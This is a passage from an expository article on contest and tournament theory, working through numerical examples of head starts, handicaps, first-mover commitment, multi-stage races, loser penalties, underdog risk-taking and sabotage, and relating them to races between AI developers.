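An organizer who wants effort would give the points to the underdog instead. In the all-pay auction with values of 100 and 50, a head start of 50 lets the underdog reach a score of 100, and the favorite must spend more than 50 to win. The underdog behaves as it did without the head start, spending nothing half the time and up to 50 otherwise. The favorite's whole range of spending shifts up by 50, so its average rises from 25 to 75.

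Total effort is then 87.5, compared with 75 under the best handicap. The head start works better because it takes away the favorite's profit of 50 without making the underdog any more likely to win. Kirkegaard points out that a head start for one contestant is equivalent to a participation fee for the other, and here the favorite in effect pays 50 to enter.

Franke, Leininger and Wasser, in *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, find that an organizer of an all-pay auction can do better still by combining the two tools. The best combination draws out effort equal to the prize's full value to the contestant who values it most. For example, if the prize is worth 100 to the favorite, the organizer could give the underdog a head start of 100 and ignore the underdog's own effort. Little of the contest would remain, because the underdog's score would only set how much effort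 the favorite needs to win.

In the lottery, Franke and colleagues find that head starts are less effective than handicaps and that combining the two adds nothing. An underdog given 5 free tickets cuts its spending from 11.1 to 6.1 while the favorite still spends 22.2, so the organizer loses 5 units of effort.

### When favoring the underdog fails

So far, each contestant has known what the prize is worth to the other. *Favoritism in Asymmetric Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2012) covers the case where each knows only its own value and how likely each of the other's possible values is. In the paper's two-player all-pay auction, giving the weaker contestant a small head start still raises total effort, but handicapping the stronger one may not.

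The underdog's value may turn out to be high or low. Compared with the rule that would draw the most effort, an all-pay auction lets the underdog win too rarely when its value is low and too often when its value is high. Handicapping the favorite helps the underdog in both cases, so it corrects the first fault but worsens the second. A head start changes who wins only when values are low, so it helps the underdog only where it wins too rarely.

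The two tools can therefore pull in opposite directions. Suppose the underdog's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50. Scaled to that range, Kirkegaard's examples give the following advice:

- If the favorite's value lies between 0 and 100, the organizer should give the underdog a head start and handicap the favorite.
- If it lies between 0 and 150, the underdog should get a larger head start, but its effort should count for *less* than the favorite's.
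- If it lies between 0 and 250, the underdog should get 125 points and its effort should count for nothing.

In the last case, the favorite spends 125 whenever it values the prize at more than that, which is half the time. Total effort averages 62.5, more than the underdog would ever spend. The Canadian grant rules likewise combined a head start for established scholars with more credit for each improvement in a newcomer's proposal. Kirkegaard suggests that this could be an effective design if newcomers value a grant much more than established scholars do.

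Favoring the underdog can make the underdog less likely to win. Lu (2021), in *A Possible Perverse Effect of Favoritism in Asymmetric Competitions*, constructs a rule under which the underdog always wins if both contestants exert equal effort. But the rule leads the favorite to work harder, so the underdog's chance of winning falls from about 43% to 41%. Lu's rule is more complicated than a head start or a handicap, which he notes always raise the underdog's chance.

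Contests of several rounds raise a different problem, because equal contestants become unequal once one of them wins a round. *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players* (Barbieri and Serena, 2022) studies a best-of-three contest in which each match is a lottery. If the prize is worth 100 and the players reach a deciding match, each spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. In the second match, the leader therefore has 75 at stake, the difference between winning 100 now and playing a decider worth 25, while the trailing player has only 25 at stake.

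The rule that maximizes effort offsets this difference completely, here by counting the loser's effort triple in the second match. Total effort rises from about 64 to about 69. Winning the first match is now worth less, so effort in it drops from about 33 to 19, but effort in the later matches rises by more.

Organizers often must set the rules before they know who will fall behind, as when a league schedules home games. Barbieri and Serena find that organizers should then favor one player in the first match and the other in the second, even though this gives equal players unequal chances of winning the contest. Earlier research on two-round contests tended to recommend favoring the first-round winner, because the prospect of an advantage makes both players try harder at the start. Barbieri and Serena attribute the difference to the deciding match, which takes place only if the player who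 is behind catches up.

### Rules for less racing

A designer who wants less effort can handicap the underdog or give the favorite a head start. When the prize is worth 100 to the favorite and 50 to the underdog, counting the underdog's effort at half instead of double cuts total effort to 24 in the lottery and 18.75 in the all-pay auction. In the all-pay auction, a head start of 50 for the favorite would end the competition.

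A one-sided rule discourages effort whichever contestant it helps, so the designer doesn't have to protect the favorite to get this result. Counting the underdog's effort eight times reduces both contestants' efforts by exactly as much as counting it at half its value, but makes the underdog the likely winner.

The most extreme option is to have no contest. Epstein and colleagues cite their earlier finding that an organizer who gives enough weight to the contestants' welfare awards the prize to the one who values it more, and nobody makes any effort. In that model, saving effort is a gain in itself. If the prize were handed to one AI developer, what that developer did with it would also matter.

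If the race resembles an all-pay auction, its rules should not help a laggard catch up. Siegel shows that an organizer who wants the most effort should cancel out differences in head starts. In the example with a head start of 40, giving the laggard 40 points, perhaps by sharing the leader's technology, would raise the leader's effort from 18 to 50 and total effort from 60 to 100.

In a lottery, the same policy has the opposite effect. If the leader has 15 free tickets and the laggard has none, the leader buys 10 and the laggard buys 25. If the laggard also gets 15 free tickets, each buys 10, so total purchases fall from 35 to 20. A government that didn't know how decisive an AI race was could not tell whether sharing technology would speed it up or slow it down. These calculations also leave out sabotage, which a handicap can make more or less attractive. Only laboratory tests of leveling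 rules can show whether people respond as predicted.

The designer must also decide whose effort matters. The fastest developer's effort may pose more danger than the total effort of all developers, and a head start can affect the two differently. Seel and Wasser (2014) study an all-pay auction between two contestants with equal prospects and privately known values. Any head start lowers total effort, but an organizer who cares about the highest effort can still benefit from giving one. *Head starts in dynamic tournaments?* (2016) finds that when equal contestants compete over several periods, a small head start raises the highest individual effort without lowering the total. A small lead could therefore speed up the hardest-working developer.

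## Who commits first, and races run in stages

The calculations so far assume that the contestants choose their efforts at the same time. But one may commit early, perhaps by building a laboratory, and the other may decide after seeing this. In a long race, both can also speed up, slow down or quit as they see who is ahead. A favorite that commits first may work harder to drive its rival out. A leader whose rival has quit can slow down in some races but not in others.

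### Committing first in a lottery

Suppose the first mover in a lottery contest has already spent *x*, and the second mover, who values the prize at *v*, must decide how much to spend in reply. As before, it adds effort until one more unit is worth only what it costs, which here happens when total effort reaches √(*v*·*x*). The second mover's effort is therefore

√(*v*·*x*) − *x*.

If *x* is as large as *v* or larger, the second mover spends nothing.

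As a rival spends more, a contestant's best reply rises at first and then falls. An underdog who values the prize at 50 spends the most, 12.5, when the favorite also spends 12.5. If the favorite spends more than that, the underdog cuts back. A favorite who values the prize at 100 spends the most when the underdog spends 25.

The first mover can work out this reply in advance. Its chance of winning is √(*x*/*v*), so if it values the prize at *w*, its expected profit is *w*√(*x*/*v*) − *x*. This profit is highest when *x* is *w*²/(4*v*), although the first mover never needs to spend more than *v*. If the prize is worth 100 to the favorite and 50 to the underdog, a favorite that moves first spends 50 and an underdog that moves first spends 6.25.

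| Order of moves | Favorite's effort | Underdog's effort | Total effort | Favorite's profit | Underdog's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| Favorite first | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Underdog first | 18.75 | 6.25 | 25 | 56.25 | 6.25 |

*Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) found that a favorite who can commit first spends more than it would in simultaneous play, while an underdog who can commit first spends less. In simultaneous play, the favorite spends 22.2, which is already past the level that draws the most spending from the underdog, so spending more makes the underdog cut back. The underdog spends 11.1, which is below the level that draws the most spending from the favorite, so the favorite cuts back if the underdog spends less. In a laboratory test, *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992), favorites who moved first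 did spend more than the simultaneous-play level.

A favorite that moves first drives the underdog out completely only if it values the prize at least twice as much as the underdog does. At values of 100 and 80, the favorite spends 31.25 when it moves first, up from 24.7 in simultaneous play. The underdog still spends 18.75. When both value the prize equally, moving first changes nothing.

With more than two contestants, committing early can be an advantage even among equals. Dixit shows that a contestant able to commit first will spend more than it would in simultaneous play if none of its rivals has a better than even chance of winning. If three contestants each value the prize at 100, each spends 22.2 in simultaneous play. If one can commit first, it spends 37.5 and the other two spend 18.75 each.

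### Who would choose to go first

The favorite in the table does best by moving second, next best by moving first, and worst by moving at the same time as the underdog. Baik and Shogren (1992, reprinted 2008), in a comment on Dixit's *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, and Leininger (1993) therefore let the contestants choose when to move.

Suppose each contestant can commit either early or late. Going early is better for the underdog whatever the favorite does. If the favorite goes early, the underdog earns 5.6 by also going early and nothing by waiting. If the favorite waits, the underdog earns 6.25 by going early and 5.6 by waiting. The favorite expects the underdog to go early, so it prefers to wait and earn 56.25. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) restates Leininger's result that the weaker player moves first and total spending is lower than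 in simultaneous play.

In an all-pay auction, the saving is larger. An underdog that commits first spends nothing, because the favorite could see and beat any amount the underdog was willing to spend. The favorite then wins with a token effort. If the favorite commits first, it has to spend 50 to keep the underdog out.

A frontrunner is therefore most likely to ease off when it can safely wait and see. These models assume that waiting does no harm, but a developer that waits in a technology race loses time. There is also less reason to expect this order of moves when each contestant's effort benefits the other, as research often does. In *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Contests with Positive Spillovers*, Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi find that the players may then choose to move simultaneously.

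### Making the commitment credible

Moving first helps only if the first mover can't change its choice later. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a textbook chapter, makes this point about two firms that choose how much to produce. If the firm that moves first could revise its output after seeing its rival's, its original choice wouldn't matter and the rival would in effect be moving first.

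A favorite can commit itself by spending money where the underdog can see it. Once the underdog quits, the favorite would like to take back most of the 50 it spent, but it can't. Announcing a budget of 50 would not have the same effect, because the underdog would expect the favorite to cancel most of it once the underdog had quit.

The underdog needs a different kind of commitment, because its advantage comes from holding back. After it has spent 6.25 and the favorite has replied with 18.75, the underdog would want to spend another 5.6. A favorite that expected this would not cut its own spending as much. To benefit from going first, the underdog needs something that prevents it from adding more later, such as a deadline or a fixed budget.

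### When a small lead ends a race

In a race with many stages, a contestant can commit a little at a time. The laggard can see how far behind it is and decide whether continuing is worthwhile. In some models, even a tiny lead makes the laggard quit.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms trying to make the same discovery. A firm's chance of making it on any given day rises with the time it has already spent on research. One firm alone would expect a profit, but if both carried on until one succeeded, both would expect a loss. One firm starts slightly earlier, and neither can work faster than the other.

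The later firm quits immediately because it foresees that staying would waste its money. If both firms continued, the earlier one would be the first to gain enough experience to make carrying on worthwhile whatever its rival did, and the later one would then have to leave. Fudenberg and colleagues emphasize that the later firm quits even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's, because it has no way to become the favorite.

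The result depends on the prize being too small for both firms to expect a profit from continuing to the end. Otherwise, neither would have a reason to leave. Likewise, a market large enough for several AI developers would keep laggards in the race.

In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player. Otherwise, the rival affects the winner's behavior only in the first stage. The textbook chapter describes a simple race that shows both possibilities. Two players take turns. On each turn, a player can stand still, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. The first to reach the finish wins a prize worth, say, 6.5.

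The outcome follows from working backward. A player two steps from the finish can always end the race on its next turn, since the prize is worth more than the 4 it would cost. A player three steps away therefore quits if its rival is only two steps away, because it has no hope of winning. If both are three steps away, whoever moves first takes one step and the other quits. The winner then takes the remaining steps one at a time, for a total cost of 3, the same as if it had no rival.

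If both contestants start four steps from the finish, the first to move would lose by walking. It would still be three steps away, and its rival could sprint to within two steps and win. So the first mover sprints on its first turn, and once its rival quits, it walks the last two steps. It spends 6, compared with 4 if it had been alone.

A small lead can be decisive here because each player sees every move and can respond before the other gains on it. Vickers (1985), in his doctoral thesis *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains that being "far enough ahead" depends on each player's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how efficient it is at research and how impatient it is. A player may therefore be behind and still make its rival quit. Harris and Vickers also studied a race in which one player's only aim is to stop the other from winning, which gives that player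 a strategic advantage.

### Leapfrogging and hidden progress

A laggard has more reason to continue if it might overtake the leader. In a second model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one. Luck plays a part in the preliminary invention, so the less experienced firm may make it first, and the other may then drop out. The chance of this can keep a laggard in a race that would otherwise have ended at the start, though often only for a time. If the laggard makes the preliminary invention late, the original leader may have built up so much experience that it carries on anyway.

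Secrecy can have the same effect as luck. In a third model, each firm takes zero, one or two steps in each period but sees its rival's progress only when the period ends. Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 20. The leader is one step from the finish and the laggard is two steps away. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

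If the leader were certain to take one step, the laggard would spend 20 for an even chance of winning 100. If the leader were certain to sprint, taking two steps, the laggard would quit, and the leader would have done better taking one. In equilibrium, both therefore randomize. The leader sprints 60% of the time and otherwise takes one step, while the laggard sprints 30% of the time and otherwise quits. The leader spends 14 on average, nearly three times what it would spend alone, although it wins 94% of the time.

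When the laggard is two steps behind, it quits and the leader walks. Sprinting would only bring the laggard to within one step of a walking leader, and in this model that position is worth nothing to it on average. When the two are level near the finish, both sprint. The size of the prize matters only while the race is close. Doubling the prize to 200 raises the leader's chance of sprinting to 80% when the leader is one step ahead, but has no effect when the leader is two steps ahead.

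The lead needed to make a laggard quit depends on how quickly each side learns what the other is doing. Halving the delay halves the lead needed, and with no delay any lead is enough. More openness between rivals could therefore calm a race when one is slightly ahead. But firms may not share this information voluntarily. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study races in which progress is secret and find that stronger patent rights need not lead to more disclosure.

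Luck and secrecy make contestants give up less abruptly. In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where progress is partly random, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Vickers's thesis describes a version in which a player wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. Effort falls markedly once one player leads, but neither stops completely until the race is won. In another version, where the winner is the first to complete a fixed number of stages, competition is fiercest when the players are close together and near the end. A lead that is large enough to reduce competition early in a race may therefore be too small to do so near the finish.

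Some experimental evidence suggests that laggards give up. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, reports that Silipo ran a laboratory race based on the model by Fudenberg and colleagues and found signs of this among pairs who did not cooperate.

### Contests of many battles

Some races consist of separate battles, like the sets in a tennis match. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) models each battle as an all-pay auction, and the first player to win a given number of battles wins the prize.

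In a race to two wins where both players value the prize at 100, the players would fight a deciding third battle so hard that neither would expect a net gain. A player who loses the first battle therefore has nothing to gain from winning the second, which would only lead to the third. That player gives up, and the other wins the second battle without effort. All the effort goes into the first battle, where each player's effort averages 50.

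A strength advantage also matters more in a longer race. If the prize is worth 100 to the favorite and 50 to the underdog, the underdog wins a single all-pay auction a quarter of the time, but in a race to two wins it gives up before the first battle. Under Konrad and Kovenock's condition, the underdog fights at the start of a race to five wins only if its value for the prize is more than 80% of the favorite's. In a race to ten wins, the threshold is 90%.

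These results change if each battle carries a small prize of its own. For example, a firm doing research might learn something from one stage that cuts its costs elsewhere. Suppose two players value the overall prize at 100 and each battle at 10.

| State of the race | Leader's average effort in the next battle | Laggard's average effort | Leader's chance of winning that battle |
|---|---|---|---|
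| Level | 55 | 55 | 50% |
| One win apart | 5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Two or more wins apart | 5 | 5 | 50% |

A player who is one win behind barely competes, because the leader would fight hard to stop it from drawing level. Once the gap reaches two wins, the next battle can't level the race, so the two compete on equal terms for the prize of 10 for winning that battle. The laggard wins half of these battles and may get back into contention. An AI developer that can sell each new model has a similar reason to keep going, however far behind it is.

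The leader cuts its effort from 55 to 5 as soon as it gets ahead, but does not cut it further as its lead grows. If the individual battles were worth more, the leader would reduce its effort less.

### When the leader can slow down

A leader can slow down after its rival quits if it would have time to respond to a comeback. In the turn-taking race, the player that sprinted at the start could walk afterward because it could sprint again if its rival returned. The rival knew this and stayed out, so the leader did not have to sprint again.

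A leader that must commit once, at the start, can't rely on such a threat. It has to spend enough to keep the rival out, which is why the favorite in the lottery spends 50 and the underdog spends nothing. In the textbook chapter's similar example of an ordinary market, a firm would produce 6 units if it had no potential rival, but it produces 8 to make entry unprofitable. Someone who saw only one firm producing might think it faced no competition.

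The favorite can spend less to deter a weaker rival. If the underdog in the lottery valued the prize at 25 instead of 50, the favorite could keep it out by spending 25, which is still more than the 16 the favorite would spend if both moved at once.

In these models, even a leader that slows down keeps moving at the cheapest pace, so stopping for safety tests would require a larger lead. In the race with hidden progress, if a leader two steps ahead stood still for one period, a sprinting rival would draw level. A leader four steps ahead could stand still for one period and still be two steps ahead, which is enough to keep the rival out of the race.

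## Loser penalties, existential stakes and gambling by the underdog

So far, a losing contestant has lost only its effort. Some losers suffer more, as when a country loses territory in a war or a defendant has to pay damages. Such a loser penalty adds to the stake. If it also applies to a contestant that quits, it makes quitting less attractive.

### Penalties that nobody can avoid

Suppose again that the favorite values the prize at 100 and the underdog at 50, but the loser of the all-pay auction also loses 100, even if it made no effort. Before counting effort, the favorite gets 100 if it wins and −100 if it loses, so its stake is 200. By the same calculation, the underdog's is 150. Efforts depend only on the stakes, so we can put 200 and 150 into the earlier formulas. The favorite's average effort rises from 25 to 75 and the underdog's from 12.5 to 56.25. The chance that the underdog spends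 nothing falls from 50% to 25%.

The penalty leaves both contestants worse off. The favorite's expected profit of 50 becomes an expected loss of 50, and the underdog expects to lose 100. Either may spend as much as 150, more than the prize is worth to either of them.

| Outcome for the loser | Stakes | Favorite's average effort | Underdog's average effort | Chance that the underdog spends nothing |
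|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives 40 | 60 and 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 83% |
| Receives nothing | 100 and 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 50% |
| Loses 100 | 200 and 150 | 75 | 56.25 | 25% |
| Loses 900 | 1,000 and 950 | 475 | 451.25 | 5% |

The contestants' stakes differ by 50 in every row, but the difference matters less as the stakes grow. If losing threatens a contestant's survival, the penalty may be so large that unequal valuations of the prize hardly discourage anyone. In the first row, by contrast, a guaranteed payment of 40 to the loser nearly ends the contest. This suggests that a promise to share the gains from AI could slow a race if the laggard believes it.

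A penalty may also fall mainly on one contestant. If only the contestant that values the prize at 50 faces a penalty of 100 for losing, it has 150 at stake against its rival's 100. It becomes the favorite and wins two-thirds of the time.

In *Contests with rank-order spillovers*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2012) analyse a general class of contests between two equal contestants whose efforts can affect each other's payoffs, with effects that may differ for the winner and the loser. In all these contests, the prize and the loser penalty influence effort only through their sum. In one example, each contestant cares about the difference between its own payoff and its rival's. This doubles the stake, because the loser misses the prize and also minds that its rival gets it. If the prize is worth 100 to each, average effort rises from 50 to 100 per contestant, so their combined effort averages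 twice the value of the prize. Enmity has a similar effect in AI race models.

Another example is research that also helps the rival. If the winner and loser benefit equally from each other's research, both contestants try as hard as they would if neither benefited. But if the winner can use half of the loser's research and the loser can use none of the winner's, the formula gives an average effort of about 59.5 instead of 50, because the rival's work makes winning more valuable.

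Betto and Thomas (2021), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, show that with spillovers, a contestant who has higher costs and values the prize less can still expect a larger payoff than its rival. Cutting an underdog's costs may even leave it worse off. In one of their settings, lobbyists donate to a candidate for office. Each lobbyist's donations make the candidate more likely to win, which raises the value of the candidate's favor to the other lobbyist.

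A disaster that would strike everyone is not a loser penalty. If each contestant would lose 100 whoever won, the stakes would still be 100 and 50. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a catastrophe that destroys what every laboratory, including the leader, stands to gain. A threat described as "existential" can therefore give a developer a reason to speed up if the threat is a rival's victory, or to slow down if it is the technology itself.

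### Penalties that quitters escape

Now suppose that the penalty of 100 applies only to a contestant that competes and loses. The underdog gains 50 if it wins and pays 100 if it loses, so it will compete only if its chance of winning is at least two-thirds.

The favorite can still secure a profit of 50 by spending just over 50. In equilibrium, it must do equally well by entering and making no effort. It then wins only if the underdog stays out, so its expected profit is its stake of 200 times the chance that the underdog stays out, minus the penalty of 100. For this to equal 50, that chance must be 75%. The favorite makes no effort two-thirds of the time, which gives the underdog the chance of winning it needs. When either contestant makes an effort, it spends 25 on average. Across all cases, average effort is 8.3 for the favorite and 6.25 for the underdog.

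The same penalty raises total effort from 37.5 to 131.25 if the contestants can't escape it, and cuts effort to 14.6 if they can. A company can avoid the cost of a failed AI project by leaving the business, but a government that closed its own laboratories would still face a rival's AI-equipped army.

Economists have mostly studied penalties from the viewpoint of an organizer who wants effort. *Carrots and Sticks* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2012) compares rewarding the best performer with punishing the worst when each contestant knows only its own ability. Suppose nobody can leave and both options cost the organizer the same. Punishing the worst then works better if a large share of contestants are able, because even a strong contestant may come last. Punishing many contestants can backfire, since an able one may be penalized however hard it works.

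Moldovanu and colleagues find that even when contestants can stay out, the organizer should use a penalty if imposing it costs nothing. In their example, two contestants' abilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best penalty is 16% of the prize. Contestants with abilities below 0.16 stay out, but by their formula total effort is about 8% higher than with no penalty, because those who compete have more at stake.

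Later work has confirmed that the best use of punishment depends on whether contestants can leave. According to *Optimal allocations of prizes and punishments in Tullock contests*, an organizer facing equal contestants who can't leave should spend its whole budget on a single punishment, if prizes and punishments cost the same. If they can leave, it should offer a prize and a smaller punishment. Liu and Lu (2023), in *Optimal orchestration of rewards and punishments in rank-order contests*, likewise find that less efficient contestants stay out to avoid punishment, and that the organizer should punish only the worst performer, if anyone.

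Penalties can also fund a larger prize. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal prize allocation in contests*, derive an optimal design in which the losers' penalties go to the winner if the winner's effort is high enough. *Optimal Contests with Negative Prizes* treats a contestant's maximum penalty as an entry fee, which also enlarges the prize. Without a limit on penalties, the organizer can keep improving the contest by raising them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Prize and Punishment*, find that "exploding punishments" can draw almost as much effort as contestants of the highest ability would make.

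Disappointment can act as a penalty too, and people can avoid it by not trying. In *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, Ryvkin and Wu (2026) give the example of an academic who doesn't pursue a teaching award because failing to get it would hurt. In their model, a chance *P* of winning a prize is worth *P* − θ*P*(1 − *P*) of its value, where θ measures how much more losses hurt than gains please. If θ is 2, a 25% chance is worth −12.5% of the prize, so the contestant would rather have no chance. When loss aversion is this strong, the organizer should soften the penalty for coming last, although some contestants will still stay out.

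### When a higher stake leaves the gap in place

A penalty evens up a contest between rivals who value the prize differently, but it doesn't help an underdog whose effort is less effective. In the earlier lottery where both contestants value the prize at 100 and the favorite's effort counts double, each spends 22.2, a ninth less than in an even contest. If both also face an inescapable penalty of 100, their stakes double to 200 and each spends 44.4, still a ninth less than the 50 in an even contest. The favorite still wins two-thirds of the time. In the all-pay auction, the underdog stays out half the time whatever the stake.

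*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) derives the same pattern for contestants with different costs who compete in several battles at once. In each battle, both contestants spend the same amount, which is proportional to the value of winning that battle, and the ratio of their efforts depends only on their costs.

Existential stakes therefore limit discouragement in two ways. They close the gap between a contestant that cares more about winning and one that cares less. When one contestant is better at the task, they make both work much harder without changing their relative effort, so the underdog may put in more effort than it would in an even contest for a smaller stake.

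### Discouraged or short of money

A higher stake can't make a contestant spend money it doesn't have. Suppose the underdog has a budget of 20 in a lottery contest. When the favorite's stake is 100 and the underdog's is 50, the budget limit makes no difference, because the underdog wants to spend only 11.1. Adding an inescapable penalty of 100 for the loser raises the amount the underdog wants to spend to 36.7, so it spends all 20. The favorite then spends 43.2, less than the 49 it would spend against a rival with no budget limit.

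If someone gave each of the two underdogs another 10, the discouraged one would keep the money and the constrained one would spend it on the contest. Low effort by a laggard is therefore weak evidence that it has given up. China's AI developers, for example, may lack chips rather than motivation.

In an all-pay auction, a tight budget can itself discourage the underdog. When the stakes are 100 for the favorite and 50 for an underdog with a budget of 20, the favorite can secure the prize by spending just over 20. It does so 60% of the time, and the underdog spends nothing 80% of the time. Average effort is 16 for the favorite and 2 for the underdog. With the inescapable penalty added, the favorite spends just over 20 about 87% of the time, and the underdog's average effort falls to 1.

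Limiting what both contestants can spend can instead increase total effort. Moldovanu and colleagues cite Che and Gale's finding that a cap on each donor's political contributions may have this effect. If neither contestant can spend more than 20, and a coin toss settles ties, both spend 20. Total effort is then 40, compared with 37.5 without the cap. The cap stops the favorite from outspending the underdog, who then has an even chance of winning and so a reason to compete.

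### Taking risks from behind

A laggard that can't win by spending more may still win by taking a risk. Suppose the higher score wins, and the usual methods would give the leader 60 and the laggard 50. The laggard is then certain to lose. If it instead tries an unproven method that is equally likely to give any score between 30 and 70, its average score is still 50, but it wins a quarter of the time.

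The same kind of gamble that helps the underdog here would harm the leader. If its score could fall anywhere between 40 and 80, the leader would win only 75% of the time against an underdog that played safe. If the underdog gambles, the leader wins 75% of the time by playing safe and about 72% by gambling.

The laggard would gamble even if doing so lowered its average score. If the unproven method gave a score between 25 and 65, the average would fall to 45, but the laggard would win an eighth of the time instead of never. It risks little because a heavy defeat leaves it no worse off than a narrow one. A laggard that could sell whatever it produced would have more reason to protect its average.

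The example also assumes that the two gambles are independent. If the leader can use the laggard's method, and it works equally well for both, their scores rise and fall together and the leader stays 10 points ahead. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) mentions such shared luck, in its review of earlier research, as one reason the link between ability and risk-taking is complicated. It reports that tournaments usually encourage more risk than pay per unit of output does, but that weaker contestants do not always take the most risk.

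A larger stake can also lead the laggard to take more risk. Suppose the unproven method raises the laggard's chance of winning by 25 percentage points but carries a 10% chance of an accident that would lose it 200, an expected loss of 20. At a stake of 50, the extra chance of winning is worth 12.5, so the laggard plays safe, but at a stake of 150 it is worth 37.5, so the laggard takes the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might reason similarly and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Cutting corners on safety is tempting for a related reason, since it increases speed but may cause accidents. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants also responded to their opponent's last move, so one player's risk-taking could prompt the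 other's.

Whether a laggard gambles or quits depends on how far behind it is. In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) studies a race in which each player pays a running cost to stay in. A player can advance steadily or make a risky move that may carry it forward or set it back. Only the current leader can make the breakthrough that wins the prize, and it may do so at any moment. In an earlier model by Anderson and Cabral, players chose how much risk to take but could not quit, and risk did not change their average progress.

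In Liu's equilibrium, a follower that stays in the race always gambles, however poor the risky move is on average. If it played safe, the leader could do the same and the gap would never close, so the follower would be spending resources on a race it was sure to lose. The follower quits once the gap is too large, or at almost any gap if the risky move offers little hope of catching up, as in the patent races where a tiny lead is decisive.

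The leader plays safe if the risky move is worse on average than the steady pace, and gambles if it is much better. In between, Liu finds that the leader plays safe while its lead is small but gambles when the follower is close to quitting. A lucky result would then drive the follower out, and an unlucky one would still leave the leader well ahead. A larger lead therefore makes the leader take more risk in these cases, which is a problem for the safety argument.

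A larger prize keeps the follower in the race for longer. When both players gamble, doubling the prize from twice to four times the smallest one worth competing for lets the follower fall about 73% further behind before it quits. A penalty for losing that the follower would suffer even after quitting has exactly the same effect as adding that amount to the prize, so a larger penalty also keeps it gambling for longer.

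## Sabotage of the frontrunner

A laggard that can't catch up by working harder or taking risks may try to pull the leader back. Economists call this sabotage, which *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's performance. In the 1890s, the owner of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders, without promoting his own machines. An athlete who takes a banned drug is cheating but isn't a saboteur in this sense, because the drug doesn't make anyone else perform worse.

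Sabotage can help a contestant win because contests reward relative performance. If the higher score wins, taking a point from a rival is as good as gaining one, so a contestant will do whichever is easier. Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) applied this to the workplace. A bigger gap between the winner's pay and the loser's gives employees more reason to work but also to undermine each other, so an employer who fears sabotage should narrow the gap. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a survey of Australian employees, who helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. Penalties for losing should also encourage sabotage, because they raise the stake.

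### Why rivals attack the strongest

Lazear did not consider whom a saboteur would attack, which matters when there are three or more contestants. Suppose three contestants in a lottery hold 60, 30 and 10 tickets, and the weakest can destroy a tenth of one rival's tickets. Attacking the leader raises the weakest contestant's chance of winning from 10% to about 10.6%, while attacking the middle contestant raises it to only about 10.3%.

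Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, proves that the stronger rival is the better target for sabotage under most standard assumptions about how luck is distributed. A contestant must beat everyone to win, and the strongest rival is the most likely to prevent that, so sabotaging a rival who would probably have lost anyway achieves little.

In Münster's basic model, each contestant's score is its output, minus the damage its rivals do, plus luck. Each contestant keeps shifting its attacks toward its most dangerous rival until all its rivals are equally dangerous. If everyone attacks everyone else to some extent, they all have the same chance of winning, however much their abilities differ.

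Suppose one contestant is strong and the other two have costs 1.5 times as high for both production and sabotage. If luck plays a large enough part, Münster's formulas give the following result.

| Contestant | Output | Damage from rivals | Score before luck | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 61 | 39 | One-third |
| Each weaker contestant | 67 | 28 | 39 | One-third |

Each weaker contestant does about 33 units of damage, nearly 31 of them to the strong contestant. The strong contestant spends 50% more than either rival for the same chance of winning. It might do better to stay out, and Münster shows that a contest can end up attracting only the least able candidates.

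A large enough advantage partly protects the strong contestant. Once its rivals' costs are more than 1.6 times its own, they aim all their sabotage at it and it still wins more often than they do. In Chen (2003), *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, abler contestants also suffer more attacks, but the most able may not have the best chance of promotion. Some of Chen's contestants are relatively better at sabotage than at productive work.

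Contestants who are easier to sabotage also attract more attacks. In Münster's model they win less often, and productive ability again makes no difference to the chance of winning. If luck follows the distribution that makes a tournament equivalent to a lottery, a contestant half as vulnerable as each of its two rivals would win 50% of the time, against 25% for each of them. A leader therefore has a strong incentive to invest in defense.

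A contestant sometimes gains more by sabotaging a weak rival than by sabotaging the strongest one. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe models in which players attack weak rivals early in a long contest to eliminate them. When there are several prizes, a contestant may need to beat only its weaker rivals, and Hsueh finds in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* that extra prizes can redirect sabotage toward them. A market with room for several AI developers might protect the leader in this way.

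### Bystanders and two-sided contests

A saboteur bears the whole burden of an attack but shares the benefit with the victim's other rivals. In the example with 60, 30 and 10 tickets, the weakest contestant's attack on the leader raises its own chance of winning by 0.6 percentage points. The middle contestant's chance rises by 1.9 points, about three times as much, even though it took no part in the attack.

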